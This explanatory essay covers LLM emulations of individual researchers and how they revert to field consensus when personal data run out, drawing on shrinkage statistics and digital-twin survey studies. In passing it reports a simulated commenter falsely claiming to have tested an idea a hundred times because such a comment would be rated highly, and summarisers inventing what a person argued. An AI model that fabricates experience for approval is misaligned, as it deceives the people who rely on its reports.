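# How emulations of individual researchers revert to consensus when personal data runs out

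## Why emulate a researcher, and where the personal data stop

An emulation of a person is a large language model prompted or trained to answer as that person would. Builders have made emulations of philosophers, bloggers and survey respondents, and some people who work on AI safety would like to make them of researchers, so that many copies of a scarce expert could work at the same time. An emulation is built from the person's corpus, meaning everything the person has written or said that the builder gives to the model. Every corpus has gaps. When a question falls into one, the model still produces an answer, usually a fluent one, based on something other than the person's recorded views. That answer is often roughly what most of the field would have said.

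A conversation from December 2024 illustrates the problem, though imperfectly. Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University, interviewed a chatbot version of Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animals. Sankalpa Ghose had built the chatbot with Singer's cooperation. *Sentience and Beyond*, by Ghose, Häyry and Singer, includes the exchange and Singer's reaction to it. Häyry asked whether, as a precaution, scientists should stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm that meets some of the criteria for sentience, or at least face strict ethical review. The chatbot gave an answer that most members of a research ethics committee could probably have agreed with. It said that the question was complex and still debated, and that some ethical scrutiny, without necessarily halting research, would be prudent and fit the precautionary principle.

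Singer found nothing badly wrong with it, but he was puzzled to see the precautionary principle, because he thinks utilitarians should not treat it as an independent principle. He sees it as a reminder that people give too little weight to small chances of disaster. He would also have said more plainly that an animal with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain, and he would have argued with Häyry on points the chatbot did not contest.

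It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from gaps in the corpus. Häyry's question itself mentioned precaution. Ghose (2025), in *Is that what I think like?*, explains that he instructed the persona to be friendly at all times, which must account for some of the mildness. He also reports that an earlier version used the word "delves", which Singer dislikes and says he never uses. This is smaller but clearer evidence, since the word can hardly have come from Singer's prose and so must have come from the underlying model.

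Another difficulty is deciding who counts as right when a researcher disagrees with someone else's reading of their work. Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, asks whether Singer's published work points towards more caution than Singer now accepts. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, answers that he can always disown an old passage and give his reasons, at least while he is alive. Anyone who wants to predict the person rather than interpret the books therefore has to score the emulation against the person's own considered answer.

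### The case for copying alignment researchers

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, set out the basic argument for imitating researchers in the field. If a model simulates a group of alignment researchers solving the problem, it should do no worse than the real researchers would have done, and it might do better because it can run faster than real time. Imitating people is also a simple training target, and it is about as well aligned as the people imitated, provided the trained model really does pursue the target its developers set. Wentworth grants that assumption for the sake of argument.

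His ideal version is a mind upload that works for years in a quiet simulated office. Most people have in mind the much simpler approach of asking a text-predicting model for, say, a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. He expects only limited progress from this, but calls it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and would try it if very capable models arrived with no time left for anything else.

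Enthusiasts informally proposed collecting everything a person ever wrote, fine-tuning the best available model on it, and repeating this whenever a better model came out. They pictured a pocket version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone could consult it at any hour to look for flaws in a confinement scheme or explain how a proposed solution to alignment could go wrong. A later post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked why nobody had yet assembled teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers.

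In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests a more modest use, in which a forum could simulate Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and other well-known users commenting on a draft before its author publishes it. If even a model can predict Yudkowsky's objection, the author may as well address it first. This is the least demanding use of emulation, because predictable objections are the most likely to be in the corpus already. Even so, when the prompt asks for highly rated comments, a simulated Gwern may falsely claim to have tried the author's idea a hundred times without success, because such a comment would earn a high rating if it were true.

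General-purpose models already do research without imitating anyone in particular. Anthropic has built automated alignment researchers from its Claude Opus 4.8 model, each working on a single well-defined failure, such as deception, where an objective benchmark can measure whether a fix works. On harder problems, where people must judge the work, flawed judgement can let errors through, and the choice of direction matters more. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with what human research communities went on to do. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the communities but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches researchers pursued, reaching only about 18% of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. A model that imitated one good researcher's sense of what to try next might close some of that gap.

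Sceptics reply that a replica keeps the ordinary faults of the language model underneath. It makes things up, loses track of what it is doing and does not learn from experience, so a model that is poor at alignment research will stay poor at it when it writes in Yudkowsky's voice. Part of this objection is weaker now that agents like Anthropic's search the literature and propose methods themselves. Another complaint has held up better. One reader of the post about Yudkowsky, who often asks models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky would, finds that the answers lack his unique insight. Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, rated an emulation of himself at 70% for facts about his life, 20% for style and personality, and near zero for brilliant insights. These are one man's estimates, on models two years old, but their order suggests that the emulation did best where he had written the answer down.

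### How a model comes to answer as one person

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous quantity of text. Because millions of people wrote that text, the model learns to continue it in many voices, and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes the result as a simulator of many different text-generating processes. The model also acquires a pretraining prior, which is its prediction of what people will say on a subject before it has any information about the particular person being emulated. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, partly on human ratings, until it behaves as a helpful assistant, which tilts every later answer towards that one character.

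Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, blames the second stage for much of the trouble with imitation. He has published a very large corpus, but GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to him to understand "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the later model was far more intelligent and had access to millions more words of his. This is his impression of how well the models imitate him, and he reports no measurement. If he is right, better models will not necessarily make better emulations.

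Builders have three main ways of fitting a model to a person, and they often combine them.

The simplest method is to put text by or about the person into the prompt. Turchin wrote a file of facts about himself, about 300,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and placed the most predictive facts first. The prompt conditions the model's predictions on the new text but doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Gwern argues that this mostly helps a model locate an answer it could already have given. If pretraining never prepared the model for a way of thinking, no number of examples in the prompt will easily produce it. That would especially hinder emulations of unusual thinkers.

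Retrieval keeps the corpus in a searchable store and copies the passages that seem relevant into the prompt for each question. Ghose built the Singer chatbot this way and added detailed instructions. The weakness of this method is that a search returns passages even when none are relevant. lumpenspace's *RAFT*, a software tool for building such personas from forum posts and other writing, therefore discards any recollection that does not come with a verbatim sentence from the source. Without this check, lumpenspace warns, a small model summarising the retrieved passages will invent what the person "argued" in a document that contains no such argument.

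Fine-tuning continues training on the person's own text, so it does change the weights. It now takes little compute. The RAFT example persona, fitted to Gwern's forum writing, trained in about twelve minutes on two data-centre chips. An early hobby project, *Making of #IAN*, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on about 50 megabytes of its author's emails, messages and notes, because he reasoned that he was the person best suited to extend his own thoughts. The mix of training text matters. nostalgebraist, a blogger who ran a bot on Tumblr, trained it on his own posts together with a far larger amount of other people's. The bot drifted toward a generic Tumblr style, even when the prompt included his username, until he added a final round of training on his blog alone.

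Gwern hypothesizes that ordinary fine-tuning often disappoints because it stores each fact along a single path, so the model can retrieve the fact only when a question closely resembles the training text. Otherwise, the model reverts to its original priors.

The training data can be ratings instead of prose. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 research ideas each and trained a separate scoring model on each person's ratings. They then tested how often each model put a pair of ideas in the right order, on requests it had not seen in training.

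| Whose ratings trained the model | Correct on PhD 1's preferences | Correct on PhD 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Guessing would score about 50%. PhD 1's own model scored almost 27 points above that, but PhD 2's model scored nearly 25 points above it without using any of PhD 1's ratings. The advantage of a personal model was larger for PhD 2, at a little over five points. Two people are far too few to generalise from, but most of the taste that PhD 1's model captured was shared by both researchers. A language model's taste was a poor substitute for either researcher's.

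### Covered topics and silent topics

A topic is covered if the corpus contains a direct statement on it, and silent otherwise. On a covered topic, the emulation's task is close to recall. *MirrorMind* (2025) tests emulations of 200 scientists, each built from 30 to 60 publications. One of its tasks is to pick which of ten candidate papers the scientist wrote next. A scientist's next paper often continues the last one, so success on this task is weak evidence of how well the emulation handles topics the scientist has never written about.

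Those are the topics people want an emulated researcher for. johnswentworth points out that if he spends the coming decades repeating himself, a model will easily predict his posts, but nobody will need them. People ask for future research to see something that nobody has worked out yet, which takes the model well outside the existing writing.

Topics a researcher hasn't written about differ in how much the rest of the corpus reveals about them. The references attached to the Singer interview include his general books and papers on ethics and animals, but nothing by him on roundworms. Those general works still bear heavily on the question, because a careful reader who knew that Singer judges acts by their consequences could have worked out that he would not treat precaution as a principle in its own right. The emulation may fail to use this evidence, so a stronger model or a better fitting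 method could improve the answer.

Other silent topics have no relevant evidence at all. Imagine a researcher who has published only on the mathematics of neural networks, and a question about whether governments should license AI developers. The papers reveal that the author belongs to a certain field and very little else that bears on licensing. If *q* is the question, *C* the corpus and *g* the group to which the corpus shows the author to belong, then

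p(answer | *q*, *C*) = p(answer | *q*, *g*).

When a researcher's personal data carry no information about a question, the best available prediction for that researcher is the same as for any member of the group. A better fitting method cannot help, because only new data from the researcher can supply the missing information. Real cases are a matter of degree, since almost anything a person writes gives a faint hint about their other views.

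A model can also fail to use what a researcher has written about a topic. Gwern complains that chatbots do not draw on his relevant writings, and when a search misses the right passage, the model is no better informed than if the researcher had never written it.

An emulation's default is the view it expresses when the personal data do not settle the answer. The equation suggests that an emulation of a researcher will default to the field consensus, the average or most common view among colleagues, but a real model may default to something else, such as the general public's opinion or the habits of its assistant character. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use people's own texts to fill in personality questionnaires as those people would. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population's typical scores or to the model's built-in expectations.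 Average error could still be low, because most people are fairly typical.

Falling back on consensus does little harm when a researcher's opinions are typical. But the people whom alignment researchers most want to copy tend to be valuable for a heterodox view, meaning a considered position far from the field consensus, and the emulation omits that view on topics the personal data don't cover. Anyone planning to rely on such an emulation would want to know how far it falls back, whose opinion it falls back to, and what research loses as a result. They would also want to know whether its builder can detect and correct the fallback, or prevent it by asking the researcher the missing questions beforehand.

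## Why a good predictor shrinks toward the average

Even when a researcher's corpus gives some evidence about a topic it doesn't address directly, the best possible predictor moves part of the way toward the field consensus, because the average of similar people is usually a better guide than thin evidence about one person. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and they make it larger when the personal evidence is weaker. The theory is about a century old, and it provides a standard for judging emulations because it shows how much reversion to consensus the evidence justifies.

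### Weighing one person's words against the field

Suppose every researcher in a field has a position on licensing AI developers, scored from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). Across the field, the positions have mean *μ* and variance *τ*² (standard deviation *τ*). The builder of an emulation cannot see a researcher's position directly, but has *n* passages that bear on it. Each passage indicates the position with a random error of variance *σ*², since the researcher may, for example, have been joking or answering one particular opponent.

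Let *ȳ* be the average reading. A simple predictor starts at the field mean and goes a fraction *w* of the way toward that average:

prediction = *μ* + *w*(*ȳ* − *μ*)

This prediction can go wrong for two reasons. Because it moves only part of the way, it leaves out a share 1 − *w* of the researcher's real deviation from the field, which adds (1 − *w*)²*τ*² to the expected squared error. It also takes in a share *w* of the error in the readings, which adds *w*²*σ*²/*n*. The sum of the two is smallest when

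*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

Suppose positions in a field have a mean of 50 and an SD of 20, and the error in a single passage also has an SD of 20. If one passage reads 90, it gets a weight of one half, and the best prediction is 70. Four passages averaging 90 raise the weight to 0.8 and the prediction to 82. With no passages, the weight is zero and the prediction is 50. If positions and errors are both normally distributed, no other rule has a lower expected squared error. If they aren't, this is still the best rule among those that are linear in the readings.

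The formula assumes that errors in different passages are independent, so it overstates how much a long corpus helps. A language model that misses a researcher's irony in one passage will probably miss it in the others too, and averaging a hundred passages cannot remove an error they all share.

### From exam scores to batting averages

Truman Kelley, an American educational psychologist, worked out the same rule for exam scores in the 1920s. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, derives it from a model in which each observed score is a true score plus error:

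estimated true score = *R* × observed score + (1 − *R*) × population mean

Here *R* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people. It corresponds to *w*. If the mean is 100 and the reliability is 0.9, an observed score of 130 gives an estimate of 127.

Lewis warns that a reliability figure for one population does not apply to another with a different spread. If the views in a research field had an SD of 10 instead of 20, a single passage would get a weight of only 0.2, and a reading of 90 would give a prediction of 58. A predictor therefore needs more evidence before it should treat a researcher as a dissenter in a field with closer agreement.

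Kelley's rule requires the mean and spread of the population. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can pay even without them, a result that shocked other statisticians, as Bradley Efron recounts in a textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of *N* quantities and wants the smallest total squared error. The natural course is to report every measurement as it stands. In 1961 Stein and his student Willard James published a rule that has a lower expected total error whatever the true values are, as long as there are at least three quantities. The version that shrinks toward the average of the measurements needs at least four, and gives each measurement the weight

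*w* = 1 − (*N* − 3)*σ*² / *S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their average. A large *S* means that the measurements differ by more than noise would explain, so the rule shrinks them less. The group's own data take the place of a known population.

The proof is easiest to follow for the version that shrinks toward zero. If the noise variance is 1, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of *N*. The James–Stein estimates have an expected error of *N* minus the expected value of (*N* − 2)²/*S*, with *S* now measured from zero. This reduction is always positive, so the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected error. The reduction is large only when the true values lie fairly close to the point toward which the rule shrinks them.

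Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average, the share of attempts that end in a hit, for the rest of the season. The group's average so far was .265. The rule gave each player's own record a weight of only about 0.21. On a scale that equalises the noise between players, total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18. Five of the players illustrate what happened:

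| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Three of the four best starters fell most of the way back to the average or below it. They had been partly good and partly lucky, and 45 attempts were too few to separate skill from luck. Thurman Munson had been unlucky, and shrinkage moved his prediction in the right direction, though not nearly far enough. Roberto Clemente really was exceptional, and he was one of the three players for whom the rule did slightly worse than the raw record.

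Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalysed these data and included a cruder method, which predicts .265 for everybody. Its mean squared error was 68% lower than that of predictions based only on each player's own record. The James–Stein rule, which also uses the personal records, lowered the error by 71%, so nearly all of the improvement came from information about the group. An emulation judged only by average error could likewise score well with almost no information about its subject.

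### Predicting a topic the person never discussed

Every player in the baseball example had at least a short record of what was being predicted. A researcher has no such record on a silent topic, but their views on other topics may still help. To use those views, we can treat a researcher's positions on all topics as a single draw from a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean and an SD for each topic and a correlation *ρ* for each pair. When *ρ* is near 1, people far above the mean on one topic tend to be equally far above it on the other, measured in SDs. In this model, a position on one topic doesn't help predict the other if *ρ* is zero.

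Once one answer is known, and provided both topics have the same SD, the best prediction is

prediction = field mean on the silent topic + *ρ* × (known answer − field mean on the known topic).

If the two topics' SDs differ, the last term is multiplied by the silent topic's SD divided by the known topic's. The remaining uncertainty has an SD of *τ*√(1 − *ρ*²), where *τ* is the field's SD on the silent topic.

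In this example, answers on both topics have a mean of 50 and an SD of 20, and a researcher's known answer is 90. The last column gives the range that would contain about two thirds of such researchers.

| Correlation between topics | Prediction | Leftover SD | Range for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82 | 12 | 70 to 94 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 19.1 | 43 to 81 |
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 to 70 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the known answer moves the prediction by 12 points but reduces the uncertainty by less than one point. Someone who saw only the prediction of 62 would have little idea how weak it was. The bottom row describes the researcher whose papers on the mathematics of neural networks contain no information about licensing.

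With several known topics, the formula becomes

prediction = *μ*ₛ + **c**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**x** − **m**),

where *μ*ₛ is the field mean on the silent topic, **x** lists the known answers, **m** lists the field means on those topics, **K** holds the variances and covariances among the known topics, and **c** holds the covariance of each known topic with the silent one. The inverse of **K** discounts repetition. Suppose the researcher has answered 90 on two topics, each of which correlates 0.3 with the silent one. If the two known topics are unrelated to each other, the prediction rises from 62 to 74. If they correlate 0.8, it rises only to about 63, because the second answer largely repeats the first. A very long corpus on one narrow subject may therefore leave a distant topic almost as open as a short one would. The same algebra shows how much each further answer would reduce the leftover variance,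 which is useful to anyone choosing interview questions.

A corpus seldom contains a definite answer like 90. If that figure is inferred from a single ambiguous passage, the predictor has to shrink twice. It first shrinks the estimate for the passage's own topic to 70, as in the earlier example, which is 20 points above the average of 50. It then multiplies those 20 points by the correlation of 0.8 to get 16, so its estimate for the other topic is 66.

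### Why correct predictions vary less than people do

All three predictions in the table are closer to 50 than the known answer is. Predictions across a whole field should therefore vary less than the real answers, and an exact rule determines how much less.

A point predictor gives one number for each person. It is calibrated if, among all the people for whom it predicts a given number, the true answers average that number. Let *P* be the prediction and *Y* the true answer, both measured from the overall mean. Calibration means that the average of *Y* at any given value of *P* is *P* itself. It follows that the average of *P* × *Y* equals the average of *P*². The former is the covariance of prediction and truth, and the latter is the variance of the predictions. Dividing the covariance by both SDs gives the correlation:

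corr(*P*, *Y*) = SD(*P*)² / (SD(*P*) × SD(*Y*)) = SD(*P*) / SD(*Y*)

So the spread of a calibrated predictor's predictions, divided by the human spread, equals their correlation with the truth. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the predictions across the field have an SD of 16, against a human SD of 20. The missing variance is the leftover uncertainty, which has an SD of 12 (16² + 12² = 20²). The proof did not assume normality, so the rule holds for any calibrated point predictor whose predictions vary. A predictor that can only repeat the mean is also calibrated, but its predictions have no spread.

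Under-dispersion, in which simulated answers vary less from person to person than real ones, is partly correct. A set of digital twins with half the human spread has the right spread if its predictions correlate 0.5 with the truth. If the correlation is 0.5 but the twins have only a fifth of the human spread, they shrink too much, and multiplying every predicted deviation by 2.5 would reduce the error. If the twins have 90% of the human spread but a correlation of 0.3, they shrink too little, and their deviations are three times too large. An evaluator therefore has to measure correlation as well as spread. Even if the two figures match, the predictions may still be miscalibrated, for example by running ten points too high for everyone.

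All of this applies to a predictor that reports the mean. A builder could instead sample, drawing one whole possible person from everyone consistent with the corpus. For the researcher with a known answer of 90 and a correlation of 0.8, each draw would come from a distribution with mean 82 and SD 12. Sampling restores the field's full SD of 20 but makes guesses about individuals less accurate. The expected squared error doubles, and the correlation with the truth falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The difference is starker for yes-or-no questions. If 60% of a field would answer yes and the corpus gives no hint, predicting yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but produces no variety. Sampling yes 60% of the time reproduces the split but is right only 52% of the time.

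The choice between a single best guess and samples depends on the use. An author who wants to know one researcher's most likely objection needs the best guess. Someone building a simulated research group meant to contain real disagreement needs samples. The builder has to draw each member's views on all topics together, because drawing them separately would produce combinations of opinions that hardly anyone holds.

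Language models normally produce text by sampling, so when the corpus leaves a question open, an ideal emulation would give different plausible answers on different runs. A user who reads only one run sees a definite opinion and no sign that another run might have given the opposite one.

### The cost to unusual people

Shrinkage minimises average error across people, most of whom are fairly typical. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a simulation of ten quantities, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Compared with the raw measurements, the James–Stein rule lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 across a thousand runs. It reduced the error on each of the nine but raised it on the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04.

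The formula for *w* implies that shrinkage is less accurate for a person than their own readings alone when the square of their true deviation from the field mean exceeds 2*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*. In the licensing example with one passage, this applies to anyone more than about 35 points from the mean. If the field is normally distributed, these are the roughly 8% of people with the most heterodox views.

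Shrinkage is a bigger problem on a silent topic, because there are no direct readings to use instead. The prediction of 82 in the earlier table is correct on average for people whose known answer is 90. But people whose true position on the *silent* topic is 90 have known answers that average only 82, so their predictions average 50 + 0.8 × 32, or about 76. With a correlation of 0.3, their predictions average about 54. In general, the predictor recovers on average a fraction *ρ*² of a person's true deviation, so it can be perfectly calibrated and still understate almost every heterodox view.

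Choosing a researcher to emulate because the corpus is full of unusual opinions need not make the predictions invalid. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) explains that an estimate combining the data correctly with the right prior distribution stays correct even if someone takes an interest in the case only because its data look extreme. The predictions can be invalid, however, if the researcher is chosen because colleagues know the person to be original in ways the corpus does not show, since that knowledge should have gone into the predictions and did not.

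Clemente's other seasons had already shown him to be an exceptional hitter, and Efron and Morris deliberately included him in the sample to test the method on an extreme player. The rule did not use those seasons, so it treated him like any other player in the group. Efron calls this the "Clemente problem".

Statisticians can partly remedy this by capping the adjustment. If the prediction may never move more than one standard deviation of noise from a player's own record, the prediction for Clemente becomes .334, but about a tenth of the overall gain is lost. Pericchi and Pérez instead change the assumed distribution of ability. Under a normal distribution, the rule shrinks every player by the same proportion, and a wider normal distribution would only shrink everyone less. They use a Cauchy distribution, under which extreme talent is much more common, so a very unusual record is better evidence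 of an unusual player. The prediction for Clemente rises from .290 to .314, and the total error for all 18 players falls by 5%.

Both remedies give more weight to the person's own record when it is extreme, so they offer little help on a topic where the person has no record.

### The public, the field or the person's school

Every formula so far assumes that the group has already been chosen. In Efron's chapter, this problem appears as the question "Which others?", and the answer can matter more than anything in the corpus. Suppose the average position on licensing is 65 among the public, 50 in the researcher's field, and 80 in the researcher's school of thought. In the last column, the researcher's corpus is a single passage that scores 40, with an error SD of 20 as before.

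| Group | Mean | SD | Prediction with no passage | Prediction after one passage reading 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 65 | 25 | 65 | 50 |
| Field | 50 | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| School | 80 | 10 | 80 | 72 |

With no passage, the prediction is the group's mean, which ranges over 30 points for the same person depending on the group chosen. The school is the best choice for a typical member, since its members lie closest to their mean, but the worst for a researcher who has broken with it on this question. Because the school's spread is narrow, the predictor treats the passage largely as noise, and a clear statement of dissent moves the prediction by only eight points. The mean of a small school is also unreliable, since it may be an average of only five people.

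It is often better to shrink each person's estimate toward a value predicted from what is known about them than toward the overall average. Efron's chapter uses kidney tests on 157 volunteers, whose scores decline with age. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, but a line fitted to all 157 gives −1.46 at that age, and most statisticians would trust the line for a new 55-year-old donor. A rule of the James–Stein type can then shrink each person's estimate toward the value expected at their age. For a researcher, training, collaborators and school could replace age, with their weights estimated from the data.

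No formula fully settles which cases belong together. Efron describes a comparison of brain scans from dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations. A standard test flagged 198 locations as different when applied to all of them together, but flagged 281 in the front half of the brain and none in the back when applied to each half separately. Efron leaves open which analysis is correct.

### Where the model breaks down

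Lewis concedes that the assumptions behind the test-score model never hold outside simulated data, but defends the formulas as useful. That defence is reasonable for exam scores, but researchers' opinions fit the assumptions less well.

Opinions often come in camps. Suppose half of a field sits at 10 on some question and half at 90, so the mean is 50, and a passage by one researcher gives a reading of 70 with an error SD of 20. A normal model with the same mean and overall spread shrinks that reading to 66. The correct estimate is about 89, further from the average than the reading itself, because a reading of 70 almost certainly comes from someone in the upper camp. Efron gives a formula for such cases. With a noise variance of 1, the best estimate from a reading *z* is *z* + *f*′(*z*)/*f*(*z*), where *f* is the density of readings across the whole group and *f*′ is its slope. The estimate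 moves toward wherever readings are more common, which may not be toward the centre. With no reading and no other clue to the researcher's camp, the prediction that minimises squared error is still 50, a position nobody in the field holds, whereas a random sample from the group's distribution would be either 10 or 90.

A deeper problem is that researchers argue for their positions. A correlation measures how views go together across people, but an argument can determine one person's view whatever other people think. Suppose a proposed subsidy will favour one of two laboratories. The field is evenly split on which laboratory is more careful and, independently, on which one the subsidy would favour. Each researcher supports the subsidy if they think it would favour the more careful laboratory. Support then has zero correlation with either belief alone, so the multivariate normal formula predicts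 the field average for everyone, even though each researcher's two beliefs together determine their answer.

A language model can in principle follow such an argument, so it could do better than the formula. Peter Singer's rejection of precaution as an independent principle was a similar case. But inferring views from principles also produces errors, because people apply their principles unevenly and sometimes give one up when they see where it leads. A derived answer still needs some allowance for uncertainty, and the field's correlations do not show how much.

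The correlations may also be unknown. Estimating one requires people who have answered both questions, and research fields are small. If a survey of 30 researchers found a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.60. For a researcher with a known answer of 90, the prediction could then be anything from 47 to 74. If nobody has answered the question yet, the predictor has to estimate the correlation from similar topics. When correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 seem equally likely, the two possible predictions, 70 and 30, average out to 50. The prediction is then the field mean even though the researcher's known views are related to the question, because the direction of the relationship is unknown. It should also be less certain than a prediction about a stranger from the same field, with a leftover SD of about 26 instead of 20.

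## What digital twins of ordinary people get right and wrong

Measuring how far real emulations shrink toward the average requires comparing them with many people who have all answered the same questions. Research fields rarely provide such data, but survey panels do. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from digital twins, which are emulations of survey participants built from each person's earlier answers or an interview.

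### A panel built for the purpose

In early 2025, a team at Columbia University recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave of questions, 2,058 finished all four waves, which took them nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions. More than half came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences such as patience, classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether participants would buy various products at given prices.

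The fourth wave repeated 88 of these questions about two weeks after the third, to measure how consistently people answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, participants' second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. The team then left those 88 questions out of each person's record, put the remaining answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini, and asked the model to fill in the missing ones. The twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of the retest figure.

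That ratio makes a twin sound almost as reliable as the person because it doesn't account for random guessing, which scored 59.2%. The twins covered only a little over half of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency. Toubia and colleagues also did not test a model without personal information, so it is unclear how much of the 71.7% came from the 500 questions.

The twins made large errors on some questions. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. 98.8% of the twins correctly answered how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

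### Nineteen new studies

Between April and June 2025, a larger group led from Columbia invited the panel back, and 1,784 members took part. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. The group preregistered the studies, recording its plans before collecting the data. Many of the materials were new, so the results were less likely to be in the model's training data.

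Each twin answered the same version of each question as its human counterpart. The prompt, this time for the full GPT-4.1, contained about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers and told the model to allow for human limits and biases. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also ran the model with only the 14 demographic answers, and with the same prompt but no information about the person (an "empty persona"). A final baseline picked answers at random.

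They scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For the second measure, Peng and colleagues took each outcome, correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers across all participants, and then averaged the correlations.

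| Information about the person | Mean accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Digital twins given hundreds of answers about personality, ability and preferences were 0.002 more accurate than those given demographics alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were only 0.014 more accurate than those given an empty persona. The correlation rose to 0.197, but that corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

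Part of that 4% may not come from personal data. The empty persona has a correlation above zero because participants in many of the studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the wording. The full twins' questions varied in the same way, so some of their correlation probably comes from the wording too.

Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study of agents built from two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation. That study correlated each person's answers with their agent's across questions. This correlation can be high even when the agent has no information about the person, because nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others. A model that had learned only the average human answer to each question would score well.

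### How a twin can be accurate without personal information

Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two sets of twins try to predict their answers.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Twins that always answer 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.917 | none |
| Twins that answer two points too high | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.667 | 1 |

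The first set contains no information about how these people differ, yet it scores 0.917 because all four are near the middle. The second set ranks everyone correctly but scores far worse. Random answers also get high accuracy on this scale, averaging 0.71 against a person in the middle and 0.5 against a person at either end.

In the mega-study, correlation and accuracy diverged most on a question about how much participants felt a lack of control. Building the twins from the full set of answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the full twins show which person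 feels less in control.

An overshoot shared by every twin is easy to correct. A researcher can collect a few real answers, estimate the average error and subtract it from all the predictions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that such a correction cannot add information about individuals that the predictions lack. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged, but a twin's answer would no longer have any connection with its own person. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average.

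The mega-study's questions on online privacy are an example of this. Each participant rated how much one of six advertising practices violated their privacy, and the twins' average ratings put the six practices in nearly the same order as the human averages. Within each practice, though, the twins' ratings gave almost no information about which people minded more. Every twin gave the lowest possible rating for three of the practices, and for the other three, the correlations between the twins' ratings and people's own were between −0.07 and 0.09.

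Another study included a question about the father's level of education. The twins' personal data didn't cover this, since none of the 14 demographic questions concerned parents. Nearly all the twins answered that their father's education ended with high school. Their accuracy was 0.733, close to the average for the whole mega-study, but the correlation was only 0.126. The correlation was 0.62 for a question about whether the government should do everything possible to improve the living standards of the poor. The twins' prompts included the person's party and political ideology, which bear directly on that question.

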